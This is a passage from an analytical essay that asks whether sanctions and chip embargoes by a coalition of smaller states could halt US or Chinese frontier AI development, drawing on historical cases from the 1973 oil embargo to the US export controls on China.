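In the 1973 Arab oil embargo, the ban on particular countries mattered less than the cut in total output. Oil companies sent Arab oil to countries that could still buy it and diverted oil from elsewhere to the United States and the Netherlands, so the shortage spread across all importers. A chip embargo against one great power could be circumvented in a similar way if companies elsewhere could still buy chips freely and rent it the computing power.

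Western Europe and Japan quickly made concessions in their public statements. On 6 November the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, called on Israel to end its occupation and recognised the rights of the Palestinians. Later that month Japan called on Israel to withdraw and warned that it might reconsider its relations with Israel. The Arab producers eased the cuts for both in return. These governments imported most of their energy and had little influence over Israel, so a declaration required little sacrifice and was most of what they could offer.

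The United States had more to concede but conceded less. It continued to arm Israel, while Secretary of State Henry Kissinger negotiated an agreement in January 1974 under which Israeli forces pulled back from the Suez Canal. The Arab producers ended the embargo on the United States in March, when Israel still held nearly all the land in question.

Hufbauer and colleagues give the embargo a 3 for its result and a 3 for the contribution of sanctions, against both the United States and the Netherlands, which is just enough to count as a success under their rule. The score for the United States looks generous. The embargo probably made Kissinger's diplomacy more urgent, but he also wanted to keep the Soviet Union out of the conflict and win over Egypt, and he would have wanted both without an oil shortage.

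The embargo does show that states with much smaller economies can severely harm the United States if they control something it needs. It also prompted the importers to protect themselves. They founded the International Energy Agency in 1974 to share oil in an emergency, and the US Congress authorised a strategic oil reserve in 1975.

### Steel and meat labels

The United States has given in to much smaller threats when the issue was an ordinary trade rule. In March 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs of up to 30% on imported steel, which he meant to keep for three years. The European Union and seven other governments challenged them at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which ruled against the United States in November 2003. The European Union then prepared tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods. It chose products from states that could decide the 2004 presidential election,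 such as oranges from Florida. Bush dropped the steel tariffs in early December, before the retaliation began.

Bush said the tariffs had done their job, and the steel industry had used the time to restructure. American manufacturers that bought steel had also complained about higher prices from the start. The European threat added to this domestic pressure and gave Bush a deadline for deciding.

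The meat dispute followed a similar course. A US law required shops to label beef and pork with the countries where the animal was born, raised and slaughtered. Canadian and Mexican farmers lost sales because American meatpackers did not want to pay to keep foreign animals separate. On 7 December 2015 a WTO arbitrator allowed the two countries to retaliate with tariffs on about $1 billion of American exports a year. Eleven days later President Barack Obama signed a repeal of the labeling law. The House of Representatives had already voted for repeal that June, and the meatpackers wanted it too.

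In both disputes, the policy was worth little to the American government (V in the earlier condition was low). The WTO process also raised q, the target's confidence that complying would end the pressure, because the right to retaliate lapses once a country obeys the ruling. A threat to a tiny share of exports could therefore be enough.

An AI coalition could not count on the same help from the WTO. No WTO rule forbids a country from developing frontier AI, and Mertens notes that the United States has paralysed the organisation's appeals since 2019 by blocking the appointment of judges. The coalition might copy the choice of targets by putting tariffs on politically important industries, since such tariffs do more damage to a government than their value suggests.

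### China's rare-earth controls

Rare earths are 17 metals, some of which are essential for the powerful magnets in electric cars, wind turbines and missiles. China refines more than 90% of the world's rare earths, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). In April 2025, after President Trump raised tariffs sharply, China began to require an export licence for seven of the metals, including dysprosium and terbium, which are critical for such magnets.

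Deliveries slowed immediately, both to the United States and to other countries. Some European firms had to halt production, according to the Swedish Institute of International Affairs (2025), which suggests that the slowdown might have been a deliberate warning to the European Union not to join American trade measures. In May, the United States and China agreed to a temporary truce. The United States later dropped a recent rule that required companies to get a licence to sell chip design software to China and got easier access to rare earths in exchange, according to Tom's Hardware's *White House lifts chip design export ban on China*.

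The same thing happened on a larger scale that autumn. On 29 September the United States extended its export controls to the foreign affiliates of companies it had already blacklisted. Ten days later China announced much broader rare-earth controls (Camba 2026, *The Burn and the Choke*). They covered products made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as American rules cover foreign chips made with American technology. After Trump and President Xi Jinping met in South Korea on 30 October, both governments suspended their new measures for a year.

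According to The Wire China (2025), China's restrictions forced Washington to delay a major expansion of export controls. The United States also cut its tariffs on Chinese goods by ten percentage points and suspended measures against Chinese shipping. But China made concessions too. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) lists Chinese promises to buy 25 million tonnes of soybeans a year, act against the chemicals used to make fentanyl and suspend its retaliatory tariffs.

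The White House also announced that the deal in practice removed the controls China had imposed since 2023. This was wrong or at least premature, because the April 2025 licensing rules were still in force in December 2026. China has also kept the broader controls in reserve. On 9 November 2026 it extended their suspension by only two months, to 10 January 2027, while talks on a longer trade deal continued, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

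This is the clearest recent case of a chokepoint changing American policy, and the policy concerned technology and security. But the concession was limited, because the affiliates rule was only a month old and the White House listed no change to the older restrictions on advanced chips and the machines that make them. Camba expects the chip controls to last longer than China's rare-earth leverage.

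China also used its leverage in a way a coalition would find hard to copy. RSIS's *China's Strategic Design and Cautious Calibration of Rare Earth Leverage* (2026) describes a licensing system that lets Beijing raise or lower exports as relations change, without an irreversible cut that would permanently drive away its customers. One government can make such adjustments in days, but a coalition would have to agree on each of them. Demanding a complete halt to frontier AI would also leave the coalition less room to reward partial compliance.

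### The Greenland tariff dispute

President Trump has long wanted the United States to own Greenland, a self-governing territory of America's NATO ally Denmark. In January 2026 he threatened eight European countries that opposed him with an extra tariff of 10% from 1 February, rising to 25% from 1 June. Six of them belonged to the European Union and had sent troops to Greenland in support of Denmark.

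The European Union had already prepared retaliatory tariffs of 10% to 30% on €95 billion of American goods. It had adopted them the year before and then suspended them as part of a trade deal, but the suspension was due to expire on 7 February. Support also grew for using the Anti-Coercion Instrument, a law that permits much wider retaliation, including against American services.

On 21 January, at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Trump ruled out taking Greenland by force. PBS News' *Trump cancels tariff threat over Greenland* (2026) reported that he cancelled the tariffs later that day, saying he and NATO's secretary general, Mark Rutte, had agreed on the framework of a deal.

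Explanations for the reversal differ. The White House told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the framework was the only reason and that Trump had got everything he wanted (*On Greenland, Europe stood up, Trump blinked*, 2026). European officials believed he changed course after realising that their tariffs could begin in February and that his plan was unpopular at home. Members of both parties in Congress opposed the plan in an election year. American stocks and bonds had also fallen sharply, and Fortune (2026) reported that the S&P 500 rose 1.5% on the afternoon he backed down.

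The official American explanation is the weakest. CSIS's *Why Economic Coercion Over Greenland Would Backfire* points out that a 1951 agreement already gave American forces extensive rights in Greenland, and Denmark had offered for weeks to build on it. Trump could therefore have had most of what the framework gave him without threatening anyone.

The effects of European pressure and falling markets are difficult to separate, because investors feared a trade war, which could only happen if Europe retaliated. Brookings' *What follows President Trump's decision to step back* (2026) credits both. Bruegel's *What can Europe learn from Trump's Greenland tariff threats?* (2026) gives more weight to Europe's visible readiness to retaliate, while Nathalie Tocci, an Italian political analyst, said Trump was scared of the markets, not of Europe. The European threats probably helped, partly by frightening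 investors, but nobody can show they would have been enough without the opposition in Washington.

The final settlement supports the view that Trump gave up his main demand. On 22 September 2026 he signed an agreement with the prime ministers of Denmark and Greenland that reaffirms Denmark's sovereignty. It lets the United States expand its existing base and set up defence areas at two more sites, with the details subject to mutual agreement (Danish Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Agreement Between the Government of the Kingdom of Denmark*). It stops short of the American takeover he had called for (Sutherland, 2026, *Understanding Trump's Deal With Denmark*). The New York Times called it "a major retreat" (quoted in Goddard, 2026, *Trump Retreats On Greenland Ambitions*). Washington still made some gains, including limits on the role of rival powers in Greenland (The Brussels Times, 2026,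 *Denmark, Greenland and US sign security agreement*).

Greenland is an encouraging precedent for smaller states, but it was an easier case than frontier AI would be. The Europeans were trying to prevent an action Trump had not yet taken, and the risk to Denmark's territory united governments that disagree about much else. They also never had to carry out their threat to retaliate. The Inquirer notes that doing so would have been a harder test of unity between countries such as France, which wanted a tougher line, and more cautious ones such as Italy.

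That unity did not extend to ordinary trade. In June 2026 Trump threatened much higher tariffs unless the European Union removed its duties on American industrial goods by 4 July, and the EU gave in (South China Morning Post, *EU bows to Trump pressure on tariffs but warns of future chaos*, 2026). It did so even though the US Supreme Court had weakened Trump's legal tools in February by ruling his emergency tariffs unlawful. *How Middle Powers Are Responding to Trump's Tariff Shifts* (Weisel, 2026) found that the EU and the Pacific trading countries wanted to depend less on the United States but were not trying to form a bloc against it.

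### Do large states yield only on minor matters?

Most of these cases fit the common view that a large state will give way on a limited trade issue but not on its core security. The United States dropped its steel tariffs and meat-labelling rules to protect at most a few billion dollars of exports, while Italy, Japan, the Soviet Union and Russia continued their wars under much heavier sanctions.

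In the exceptions, the government could retreat and keep most of what it needed. Trump described Greenland as a matter of national security but gave up the claim to own it, and the United States still had its bases there. The United States also suspended a security rule to get rare earths, while keeping its older chip controls. France gave up future arms sales to Taiwan but kept the income from the jets it had already sold.

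To predict whether a government will yield, it is therefore more useful to ask what it would lose by complying and whether it could get the same benefit another way. Whether it calls the matter a security issue is a poor guide. To comply, Japan's leaders would have had to abandon years of conquest in China, and they saw no substitute for it.

Britain's retreat from Suez is harder to explain this way, because Britain gave up a military operation already under way and got nothing in return. Britain was unusually easy to move because the financial pressure threatened the pound within days, the operation had divided the country, and the pressure came from the United States, which had a much larger economy and was an ally Britain relied on for its defence. A coalition of smaller states would have none of these advantages over China and few over the United States. It would be the weaker ally, and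 American AI developers could keep working for some time with the chips they already own.

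## Have sanctions ever stopped a strategic technology programme?

Threats of sanctions have kept some countries from starting nuclear weapons programmes and have made a few others stop. Most of the governments that gave way depended on the United States for trade, loans or military protection. No sanctions have yet made the United States or China give up a strategic technology.

### Miller's study of nonproliferation sanctions

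In the 1970s the US Congress passed laws to punish countries that seek nuclear weapons. One of them, the Glenn Amendment, cuts off a wide range of aid and trade. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2023), a president with reliable information about a violation has to make a formal determination and cannot simply decline to apply the laws.

In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller analysed a global sample of countries from 1950 to 2000, assembled a dataset of American nonproliferation sanctions and studied the South Korean and Taiwanese nuclear programmes in detail. He found that once the threat of sanctions became credible, in the late 1970s, it deterred countries that depended on the United States from starting a nuclear weapons programme, but that sanctions rarely stopped programmes already under way.

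Miller later quantified the second finding in his book *Stopping the Bomb*. Sanctions ended an existing nuclear weapons programme in three of 22 cases (14%), according to Matthew Fuhrmann's review in *ISSF Roundtable XI-9* (Saunders, Coe and colleagues, 2019). The low rate reflects the same selection effect, since the leaders with the most to lose from sanctions had not pursued nuclear weapons.

The few successes came when a government had misjudged the penalties it would face. South Korea and Taiwan began their programmes before the American sanctions laws existed and did not expect punishment. Iraq and Iran expected sanctions only from Washington. Both backed down after many other countries joined, though Iran did so only for a time.

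Miller's doctoral thesis (2014) finds that countries dependent on the United States became less likely to seek nuclear weapons after the sanctions laws came in. Having American troops on their soil might also have reduced their need for a bomb, but that protection was already in place in the 1950s. The timing therefore supports Miller's explanation, though other things changed in the same years. Julia Macdonald, another reviewer in the roundtable, points out that exporting countries founded the Nuclear Suppliers Group in the mid-1970s to restrict sales of nuclear technology. Some governments may have given up because they could not get the equipment rather than because they feared sanctions.

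Andrew Coe, a third reviewer, thinks Miller neglects the Soviet Union. Coe and Jane Vaynman have argued that the two superpowers in effect colluded. They say each superpower restrained its own friends because, if it let them build nuclear weapons, the other would let its friends build them too. A halt to frontier AI would have no such pair of enforcers, because the two states best able to police it are the ones the coalition wants to stop.

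Miller's main finding is also of little help to a coalition that wants to halt the American and Chinese projects, which are far past the starting stage. It is more encouraging for the narrower aim of stopping developers from escaping an embargo by moving to a third country. A credible threat of sanctions might persuade that country not to host them, especially if it traded heavily with the coalition.

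### South Korea stopped and North Korea did not

South Korea began its nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, when President Park Chung-hee feared that American troops would leave. He planned to buy a French plant that could extract plutonium from used reactor fuel. In 1975 American officials warned that the purchase would endanger the alliance and loans for South Korea's nuclear power stations. Canada, which was selling South Korea a reactor, also objected. South Korea cancelled the purchase in January 1976.

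The pressure worked because one sender controlled both the money and the military protection that South Korea needed. Even so, such promises needed continued attention to hold. Taiwan promised in 1976 to give up work that could lead to a bomb, but its scientists later resumed it. In 1988, a senior Taiwanese nuclear scientist who was informing for the CIA fled to the United States, and Washington then made Taiwan shut down its main research reactor. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel Making* reviews the South Korean case alongside attempts to influence Iran, Pakistan, and West Germany's nuclear trade with Brazil, and concludes that optimism about America's power to dissuade countries from making nuclear fuel is misplaced.

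North Korea had much less to lose. *North Korea Defied the Theoretical Odds* (Miller and Narang, 2018) describes how the Soviet Union and China refused to help it build a bomb in the 1960s, and how it had decided by the end of the 1970s to proceed alone. It chose a reactor that ran on natural uranium and didn't need heavy water, so that foreign suppliers would have little to withhold. An AI developer under sanctions might similarly design its systems for whatever chips it could still get.

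China repeatedly obstructed UN sanctions on North Korea in 1993 and 1994. It opposed a North Korean bomb but was more afraid that strong sanctions would bring down the regime and send refugees across the border. In October 1994 the United States and North Korea agreed on a freeze instead. North Korea stopped operating its plutonium facilities, and the United States promised fuel oil, help with two power reactors and steps towards normal relations.

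The freeze lasted eight years, longer than most advocates of an AI slowdown are asking for. But the United States delivered the oil late, was slow to start on the reactors and lifted few sanctions. North Korea secretly acquired equipment for enriching uranium, a different way to make a bomb. The agreement collapsed in 2002 and 2003, and North Korea tested its first nuclear device in October 2006. Miller and Narang conclude that the case shows the limits of export controls and of sanctions by a single country, and that rewards may matter at least as much as penalties in dealing with North Korea.

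Miller is less favourable to rewards, because offers to France and Pakistan failed. Coe replies that the offers gave neither country a reason to stop, because both expected to get the benefits anyway. A coalition that offered the United States or China a benefit for halting AI would have to be able to withhold it if the country continued.

The United States cut off aid in the late 1970s over Pakistan's nuclear programme. It restored aid on a large scale after the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979, because it needed Pakistan's help against Soviet troops. Pakistan continued the programme and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Members of an AI coalition that rely on American forces could face a similar choice between sanctions and their own security.

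Sanctions may also deserve less credit than Miller gives them. 38 North's *Why North Korea Got the Bomb (And Iran Did Not, for Now)* (2026) argues that the use of force made the difference. Israel bombed reactors in Iraq in 1981 and Syria in 2007 and attacked Iran's nuclear programme in 2025 and 2026, while South Korean presidents ruled out a strike on North Korea. The argument is weaker for Iraq, because Saddam Hussein expanded his secret weapons work after the 1981 attack and gave it up only after the 1991 Gulf War, under inspections and sanctions. Still, the role of force is a reason not to credit sanctions alone with stopping Iraq or Iran.

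The nuclear cases also show that senders do not always reward compliance. Miller's *The Eroding Value of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (CNAS, 2019) lists countries that limited their programmes and were punished anyway. Iraq dismantled its weapons but remained under crippling sanctions until the invasion of 2003. Libya gave up its programme the same year, and in 2011 the United States backed the air campaign that helped overthrow Gaddafi. The United States reimposed sanctions on Iran in 2018, despite evidence that Iran was keeping to its nuclear agreement. Each case lowers q, the term in the earlier condition for how likely a target thinks it is to get relief if it complies. A coalition with no record of its own would face the doubts that other senders had created.

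Governments connect both frontier AI and nuclear weapons with survival, and fear that rivals will get them first. Halting either programme would leave a government less secure, but frontier AI also earns revenue, so halting it would hurt investors, customers and some of the country's largest companies too. Those companies would lobby against a halt, although a coalition could also put pressure on them directly, which it could not do with a state weapons laboratory.

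### Pacific opposition to French nuclear tests

The campaign against French nuclear testing comes closest to what an AI coalition would attempt, because smaller states tried to stop a much stronger nuclear power's programme. France exploded 46 nuclear devices in the atmosphere over French Polynesia between 1966 and 1974, according to its atomic energy commission (CEA, 2026). Wind could carry the fallout to other countries.

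Opposition to French nuclear testing in the Pacific peaked in 1973. Most of the economic pressure came from consumers and unions, not from government sanctions. Australians informally boycotted French wine and mustard, and the postal union interrupted mail to and from France, which Prime Minister Gough Whitlam dismissed as "maverick action", according to The Strategist. New Zealand sent a frigate with a cabinet minister on board to the test site at Mururoa Atoll, NZHistory recounts.

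Australia and New Zealand also sued France. In June 1973 the court told France to avoid tests that dropped fallout on their territory while the case was pending (International Court of Justice, *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)*). France denied that the court had jurisdiction, stayed away from the hearings and continued testing that summer and the next. In 1974 it announced that it would end atmospheric tests, and that December the court closed the case, ruling that the two countries had got what they wanted.

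The protesters had asked only for an end to atmospheric tests. France met this demand by moving its tests underground, and it carried out another 147 in Polynesia by 1996, more than three times as many as before. The move underground protected the protesters' populations from fallout, but France's weapons programme continued.

It is uncertain whether they caused even that change. In 1974 the French government said its programme had advanced enough to test underground once that summer's series was over (quoted in documents of the International Court of Justice). Although the government had an obvious motive to deny giving in to pressure, it must have prepared for the change well in advance, because an underground test needs deep shafts and new instruments, and France carried out its first one in the Pacific in June 1975. One French official told The Press (1975) that New Zealand's protests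 had not been a factor, while others indicated that they might have been. A campaigner interviewed in Don't Bank on the Bomb's *How the Refusal to Buy from France Helped End Nuclear Testing* says the court case forced France to test underground, but the evidence does not support so strong a claim. The protests may have hastened a move that France was already able to make.

Australia later tried to deny France uranium, or at least made a gesture of doing so, when Prime Minister Bob Hawke suspended shipments in June 1983 (The Canberra Times' *Times Past June 22 1983*). France had other suppliers and continued nuclear testing. The ban was expensive for Australia, partly because the government had to buy the uranium that a mining company could no longer sell to France. In 1986 the government decided to resume exports, which it expected to improve its budget by A$66 million in 1986–87, according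 to The Northern Miner. The Australian Democrats (1987), a party opposed to the sales, noted that the government also hoped to win a quarter of the French uranium market in the 1990s.

France also threatened retaliation. British diplomats reported that Jacques Chirac told a rally France would refuse to approve New Zealand's farm exports to the European Community in 1986 unless New Zealand stopped working against French interests (SBS's *Did Australia 'cave' to Chirac's threats over opposition to nuclear testing?*).

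In June 1995 Chirac, by then president, ended a three-year pause in testing. He announced eight underground tests that would finish by May 1996, and said France would then sign a treaty banning all nuclear tests. This time governments in the region did more. Australia withdrew its ambassador from Paris (The Independent's *French nuclear test row grows*) and rejected a French company's bid to supply $500 million worth of training jets (Dixit, 1995, *French Test the Tempers in Region*). Western Samoa and Tuvalu stayed away from the South Pacific Games in Tahiti, and Fiji's hotel association boycotted French wine (The Canadian Encyclopedia's *France Resumes Nuclear Tests*).

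However, Australia avoided general trade sanctions. A government statement circulated by the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, ruled out "any trade or other direct economic restrictions". The government kept its policy of signing no new uranium contracts with France until France joined a test ban. Some newspapers reported a suspension of uranium sales, but existing contracts had several years to run and would continue (Brown, 1995, *Australian uranium*). Cabinet papers released later show that ministers feared for exports to Europe, including kangaroo meat, and for a possible $1 billion expansion of the Olympic Dam mine (Jean, 2017, *French nuclear test tensions threatened Olympic Dam expansion plans*).

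The consumer boycott spread to Europe. Sweden's National Peace Council claimed that it cut Sweden's French wine imports by 40% (The Independent's *Chateau Mururoa*). Bentzen and Smith's *French Nuclear Testings and Consumption of French Wine in Denmark* used monthly import data to separate the boycott's effect from longer trends. It found a temporary fall in Danish imports of French wine in late 1995 and early 1996, and possibly a small permanent one for red wine. The damage to France as a whole was slight. It remained the world's leading tourist destination in 1995, and lost wine sales were almost the only economic cost, according to The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits*.

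Chirac stopped the nuclear tests in January 1996, after six of the planned eight and about four months ahead of schedule. France signed the test ban treaty that September and dismantled its Pacific test site. The protests probably shortened the series. The Independent had predicted after the first explosion that Chirac would ignore the criticism and try to finish early. But he had promised from the start that this series would be the last, and it was partly meant to collect data for computer simulations that would replace testing. The CEA launched its simulation programme when the tests ended, to keep the weapons safe and reliable.

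In both periods France gave up a method once it had another way to maintain its nuclear weapons. Governments under pressure over AI might make a similar concession. For example, they could agree to stop the very large training runs a coalition objected to, while their developers looked for improvements that needed less compute.

The Pacific states had less economic leverage than an AI coalition would have. They bought little from France and sold it nothing it couldn't replace, whereas ASML and the chipmakers of Taiwan and South Korea supply goods that frontier AI developers cannot soon get elsewhere. The campaign is therefore poor evidence of what withholding such goods could achieve. It is better evidence of whether states will keep up sanctions that lose them money, since Australia, a rich country with strong public support for action, dropped its uranium ban after about three years to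 save money.

### US chip controls on China

The main modern test of denial began in October 2022, when the United States banned unlicensed sales to China of the fastest AI chips and equipment for making advanced chips. The ban also applied to chips made in Taiwan, under the foreign direct product rule, which extends American export controls to foreign goods made with American technology. Japan and, under American pressure, the Netherlands tightened their own controls on equipment in 2023.

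The controls have always been partial. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, responded to the first rules by making versions for China with slower links between chips. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, used about 2,000 of them to train the model that made it famous. The US government banned those versions a year after the first rules, so Nvidia designed another. The government blocked that one in April 2025, allowed it again in July, and in December said it would permit sales of a much stronger chip, the H200. The results of the controls therefore reflect the fact that China could legally buy some useful foreign chips for most of the period.

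Chinese companies also got chips illegally. The researchers Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because smugglers hide their trade, often by buying through companies in third countries. Chinese developers can also get computing power without smuggling chips, by renting it from data centres abroad.

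China's production of AI chips grew, but from a low level. Jeffrey Kessler, the American official in charge of export controls, told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, would make at most 200,000 that year, while Nvidia was selling millions. Kessler had a motive to show that the controls were working, but even twice his figure would have left Huawei far behind. Some of Huawei's earlier supply also came from abroad. An intermediary obtained more than two million Huawei processor dies from TSMC, the Taiwanese chipmaker, before TSMC discovered the deception in 2024.

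Huawei made up for weaker processors by using more of them. In 2025 it began selling a system that linked 384 of its processors and could do more calculations per second than Nvidia's equivalent 72-processor system, but used about four times as much electricity. The substitute was inferior but usable, particularly in China, which was adding power stations quickly.

Another constraint was high-bandwidth memory, the stacks of memory chips that AI processors need to supply them with data fast enough to keep them busy. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024, but Chinese companies had already stockpiled it. In September 2025, Huawei announced that its next processors would use high-bandwidth memory of its own.

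The effect of chip export controls on China's total compute is clearer than their effect on any one company. According to Epoch AI, China had about a fifth as much compute as the United States in May 2025. The controls cannot explain all of this gap, because American companies also invested far more. But Chinese developers said they couldn't get the chips they wanted. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money.

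Chinese AI models have stayed much closer to American ones than these hardware figures suggest. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, put China only about half a year behind, according to InternetUA's *Китай ще на крок ближче до чипової незалежності* (2026). That is one person's judgement, but it fits the narrow American lead that Stanford measured in March. Chinese developers have trained models more efficiently and learned from published research, and American companies accuse some of them of training on the answers of American models. The last two methods rely on other developers' work, so if American development stopped, Chinese developers would have less to copy, and their shortage of compute might slow them more than it has so far.

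### China's attempt to make its own lithography machines

Lithography uses light to print a chip's pattern onto silicon. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography prints the finest patterns. Only ASML sells EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not allowed any to go to China. Chinese factories use the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) method. The most advanced version, immersion DUV, puts water between the lens and the silicon to sharpen the image. Chipmakers can print finer patterns with it by exposing each layer of the chip several times, but this is slower and produces more defective chips.

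In July 2026 China moved its own immersion DUV machines from prototypes to production (Li, 2026, *China's first home-grown immersion DUV production reveals real test beyond prototypes*). A state-backed company in Shanghai was due to deliver the first machines that year to the chipmakers SMIC and Hua Hong and the memory maker CXMT, according to ChinaTechNews's *'Mid-2030s at the earliest'* (2026). ASML's shares fell by more than 7% in a day. A month earlier the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, had predicted that China would not make such machines on a commercial scale until the mid-2030s.

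The forecast may still prove right about scale. *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts Chinese output at about five lithography machines a year, against 130 from ASML. A large chip factory uses dozens. Chinese companies are much stronger in the equipment that deposits thin layers of material on silicon and etches patterns into them, so a coalition would achieve less by restricting only those tools than by restricting lithography.

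China's work on EUV is at an earlier stage. China has a prototype machine, but James reports that it has not produced any chips. In October 2026 a Shanghai start-up called Langdao Silex showed a prototype of the light source, the hardest part of the machine to build. The prototype produced 15 watts with 90% domestic components, according to Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source*. ASML's production machines use hundreds of watts, because a weak source takes too long to expose each piece of silicon. The company expects volume production to take another three to five years, and a working light source would still need extremely precise mirrors and positioning systems. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) also concludes that China is still far behind ASML.

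### Did the controls slow China or speed up substitution?

Critics say the controls helped create the industry they were meant to hold back. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called them a failure in May 2025 and said his company's share of the Chinese AI chip market had fallen from 95% to 50%. He had billions of dollars in sales at stake, but his explanation is plausible. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers had little reason to risk production on unproven local equipment when they could buy better machines abroad. Once foreign supplies became unreliable, local suppliers gained customers who would test their products and help improve them.

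Supporters reply that China was going to do this anyway. It set up a national chip investment fund in 2014 and made self-sufficiency in chips a goal of its industrial policy in 2015, years before the October 2022 rules. Without the controls, the state would still have supported local chips, and Chinese developers could also have bought all the Nvidia chips they could afford.

Much of the disagreement between supporters and critics of the controls is about time. Up to 2025, China had much less compute than its developers wanted and domestic chips did not fill the gap, which favours the supporters. The critics can point to China's progress on immersion DUV in 2026, though five machines a year cannot replace imports. Both sides can be right if the controls reduced China's computing power for several years but also brought forward the date when it no longer needs foreign machines. Nobody knows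 how far they moved that date, because nobody can observe what China would have done without them.

The controls have not stopped frontier AI in China, and they were not designed to. A temporary delay was useful for preserving an American lead, but it would not be enough for a coalition that wanted a halt.

A sudden embargo by a united coalition might do more harm than the staged controls did, because those gave Chinese companies time to stock up on immersion DUV machines in 2023, before the Dutch licensing rules took full effect. But Washington could threaten foreign firms with the loss of their American suppliers, since American companies design the leading AI chips and make much of the chipmaking equipment. A coalition of smaller states would have to enforce its embargo without that threat, and against the United States as well as China.

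## Does a larger coalition make sanctions work better?

Early statistics give little support to the hope that smaller states might make up in numbers for the power they lack individually. Cooperation between the countries imposing sanctions made no difference or was even associated with failure, although a larger coalition leaves the target fewer other places to trade and makes the sanctions harder to dismiss as one country's grudge.

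### The early evidence

Drezner (2000), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and Multilateral Sanctions*, counted at least four studies in which the countries whose sanctions succeeded had received the least help from other countries. No statistical test had found a significant link between more help and success.

Drezner first checked whether bad data explained the result. Hufbauer and colleagues had graded cooperation in each case on a four-point scale, and careless grading could have hidden a real benefit of cooperation. Drezner compared the grades for 110 cases with trade records.

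| Cooperation with the main sender | Cases | Share of target's trade with the main sender | Share of target's trade with all senders |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61 | 18% | 18% |
| Minor | 24 | 18% | 20% |
| Modest | 15 | 14% | 38% |
| Significant | 10 | 21% | 56% |

The grades matched the trade figures well. The broadest coalitions accounted for about three times as much of the target's trade as lone senders did. They also cost the target an average of 3.6% of its national income, compared with 1% for lone senders. Since higher costs generally help sanctions succeed, something else about coalitions must have reduced their chances of success. But broad coalitions were rare, so any conclusion about them depends on very few cases.

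### Why coalitions fail

Drezner's findings count against the explanation that governments form coalitions mainly over disputes in which the target will not yield anyway. If that were generally true, coalitions should be larger in territorial disputes and against old enemies, but he found neither pattern. The explanation may still fit individual cases such as Iran. The United States persuaded Japan and its NATO allies to deny Iran advanced military and nuclear technology, but Iran regarded its foreign policy as a core matter of sovereignty and did not change it.

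Another possibility is that the agreement holding a coalition together prevents it from compromising with the target. Governments with different interests often unite around a principle, and accepting less would divide them. In late 1990 Iraq offered to leave Kuwait except for two islands, but the coalition against it had formed to defend Kuwait's sovereignty and could not accept. A coalition formed to prohibit superintelligence might similarly struggle to accept an offer of a five-year pause. However, if rigid principles were causing deadlock, sanctions over violated sovereignty should have lasted longer than others, and in Drezner's data they did not.

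The evidence better fits a third explanation, that coalitions fail to enforce what they have agreed. Larger coalitions did impose higher costs on their targets, so smuggling by private firms does not seem to be the main problem. The greater danger is what Drezner calls backsliding, when a government openly lifts its sanctions. Each member's willingness to continue depends on what it expects the others to do, so one departure can lead to more, and a target that knows this has good reason to wait.

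The US grain embargo of 1980 collapsed as other exporters stopped supporting it. Canada, Australia, Argentina and the European Community at first pledged to limit their own sales to the Soviet Union. Within days the Soviets offered Argentina 25% more than the market price, and Argentina withdrew its pledge. Australia and then Canada increased their sales too.

Drezner found that coalitions were much more effective when an international organisation had called for the sanctions or enforced them. Without that support, each step up in cooperation was associated with significantly smaller concessions by the target. His estimates imply that a broad coalition without an organisation's support does much worse than a country acting alone, and that the extra cost it imposes on the target offsets only about a quarter of the disadvantage. With that support, the same coalition does somewhat better than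 a country acting alone, largely because it costs the target more.

Only 24 of the cases had an organisation's support, and organisations may prefer to back coalitions that are already solid. Still, Drezner gives plausible reasons why an organisation would help. It can direct money to members that are losing patience, as happened with Jordan and Turkey during the sanctions on Iraq. Regular meetings reassure each government that the others are holding firm. A formal decision also helps leaders resist pressure at home. In 1993 and 1994 Japan was reluctant to sanction North Korea without UN backing, partly because its political parties had embarrassing financial links to a pro-North Korean residents' association.

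Threatening to punish members that leave is less useful, because once a country has left, the others have little to gain from starting a second trade dispute with it.

### The temptation to stay out

Every member of a coalition benefits if the sanctions work, but each would benefit more if the others paid for them. *Instrumental or Symbolic?* (Walentek 2019) models this as a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does best by not cooperating, but if neither cooperates, both end up worse off than if both had.

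Suppose, with invented numbers, that a state gains 10 when its partner joins the sanctions and loses 6 when it joins them itself. If both join, each gains a net 4. If only one joins, it loses 6 and the other gains 10. If the states face this choice only once, each does better by staying out, whatever the other does.

Cooperation can be worthwhile for the two states if each would stop helping a partner that had failed to help it, and if the probability that they meet again is at least the cost of joining divided by the benefit. That threshold is 0.6 in this example, and it rises to 0.9 if joining costs 9 instead of 6.

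In the TIES data, Walentek found that states were more likely to impose sanctions together if they had spent years in the same international organisation and had a record of keeping to joint sanctions. An AI coalition would include many such states. But a country that sells chipmaking equipment would lose far more by joining than one that merely endorses the embargo, so the countries with the most to contribute would also have the most reason to stay out.

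In some past coalitions, a powerful state has overcome this problem by coercing the other members. In 1982 the Reagan administration threatened its NATO allies with a trade war to make them sanction the Soviet Union over martial law in Poland. No smaller state could put that kind of pressure on Japan, South Korea and the Netherlands at once, and the United States would be using its influence to break up the coalition.

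### Who gains inside the target country

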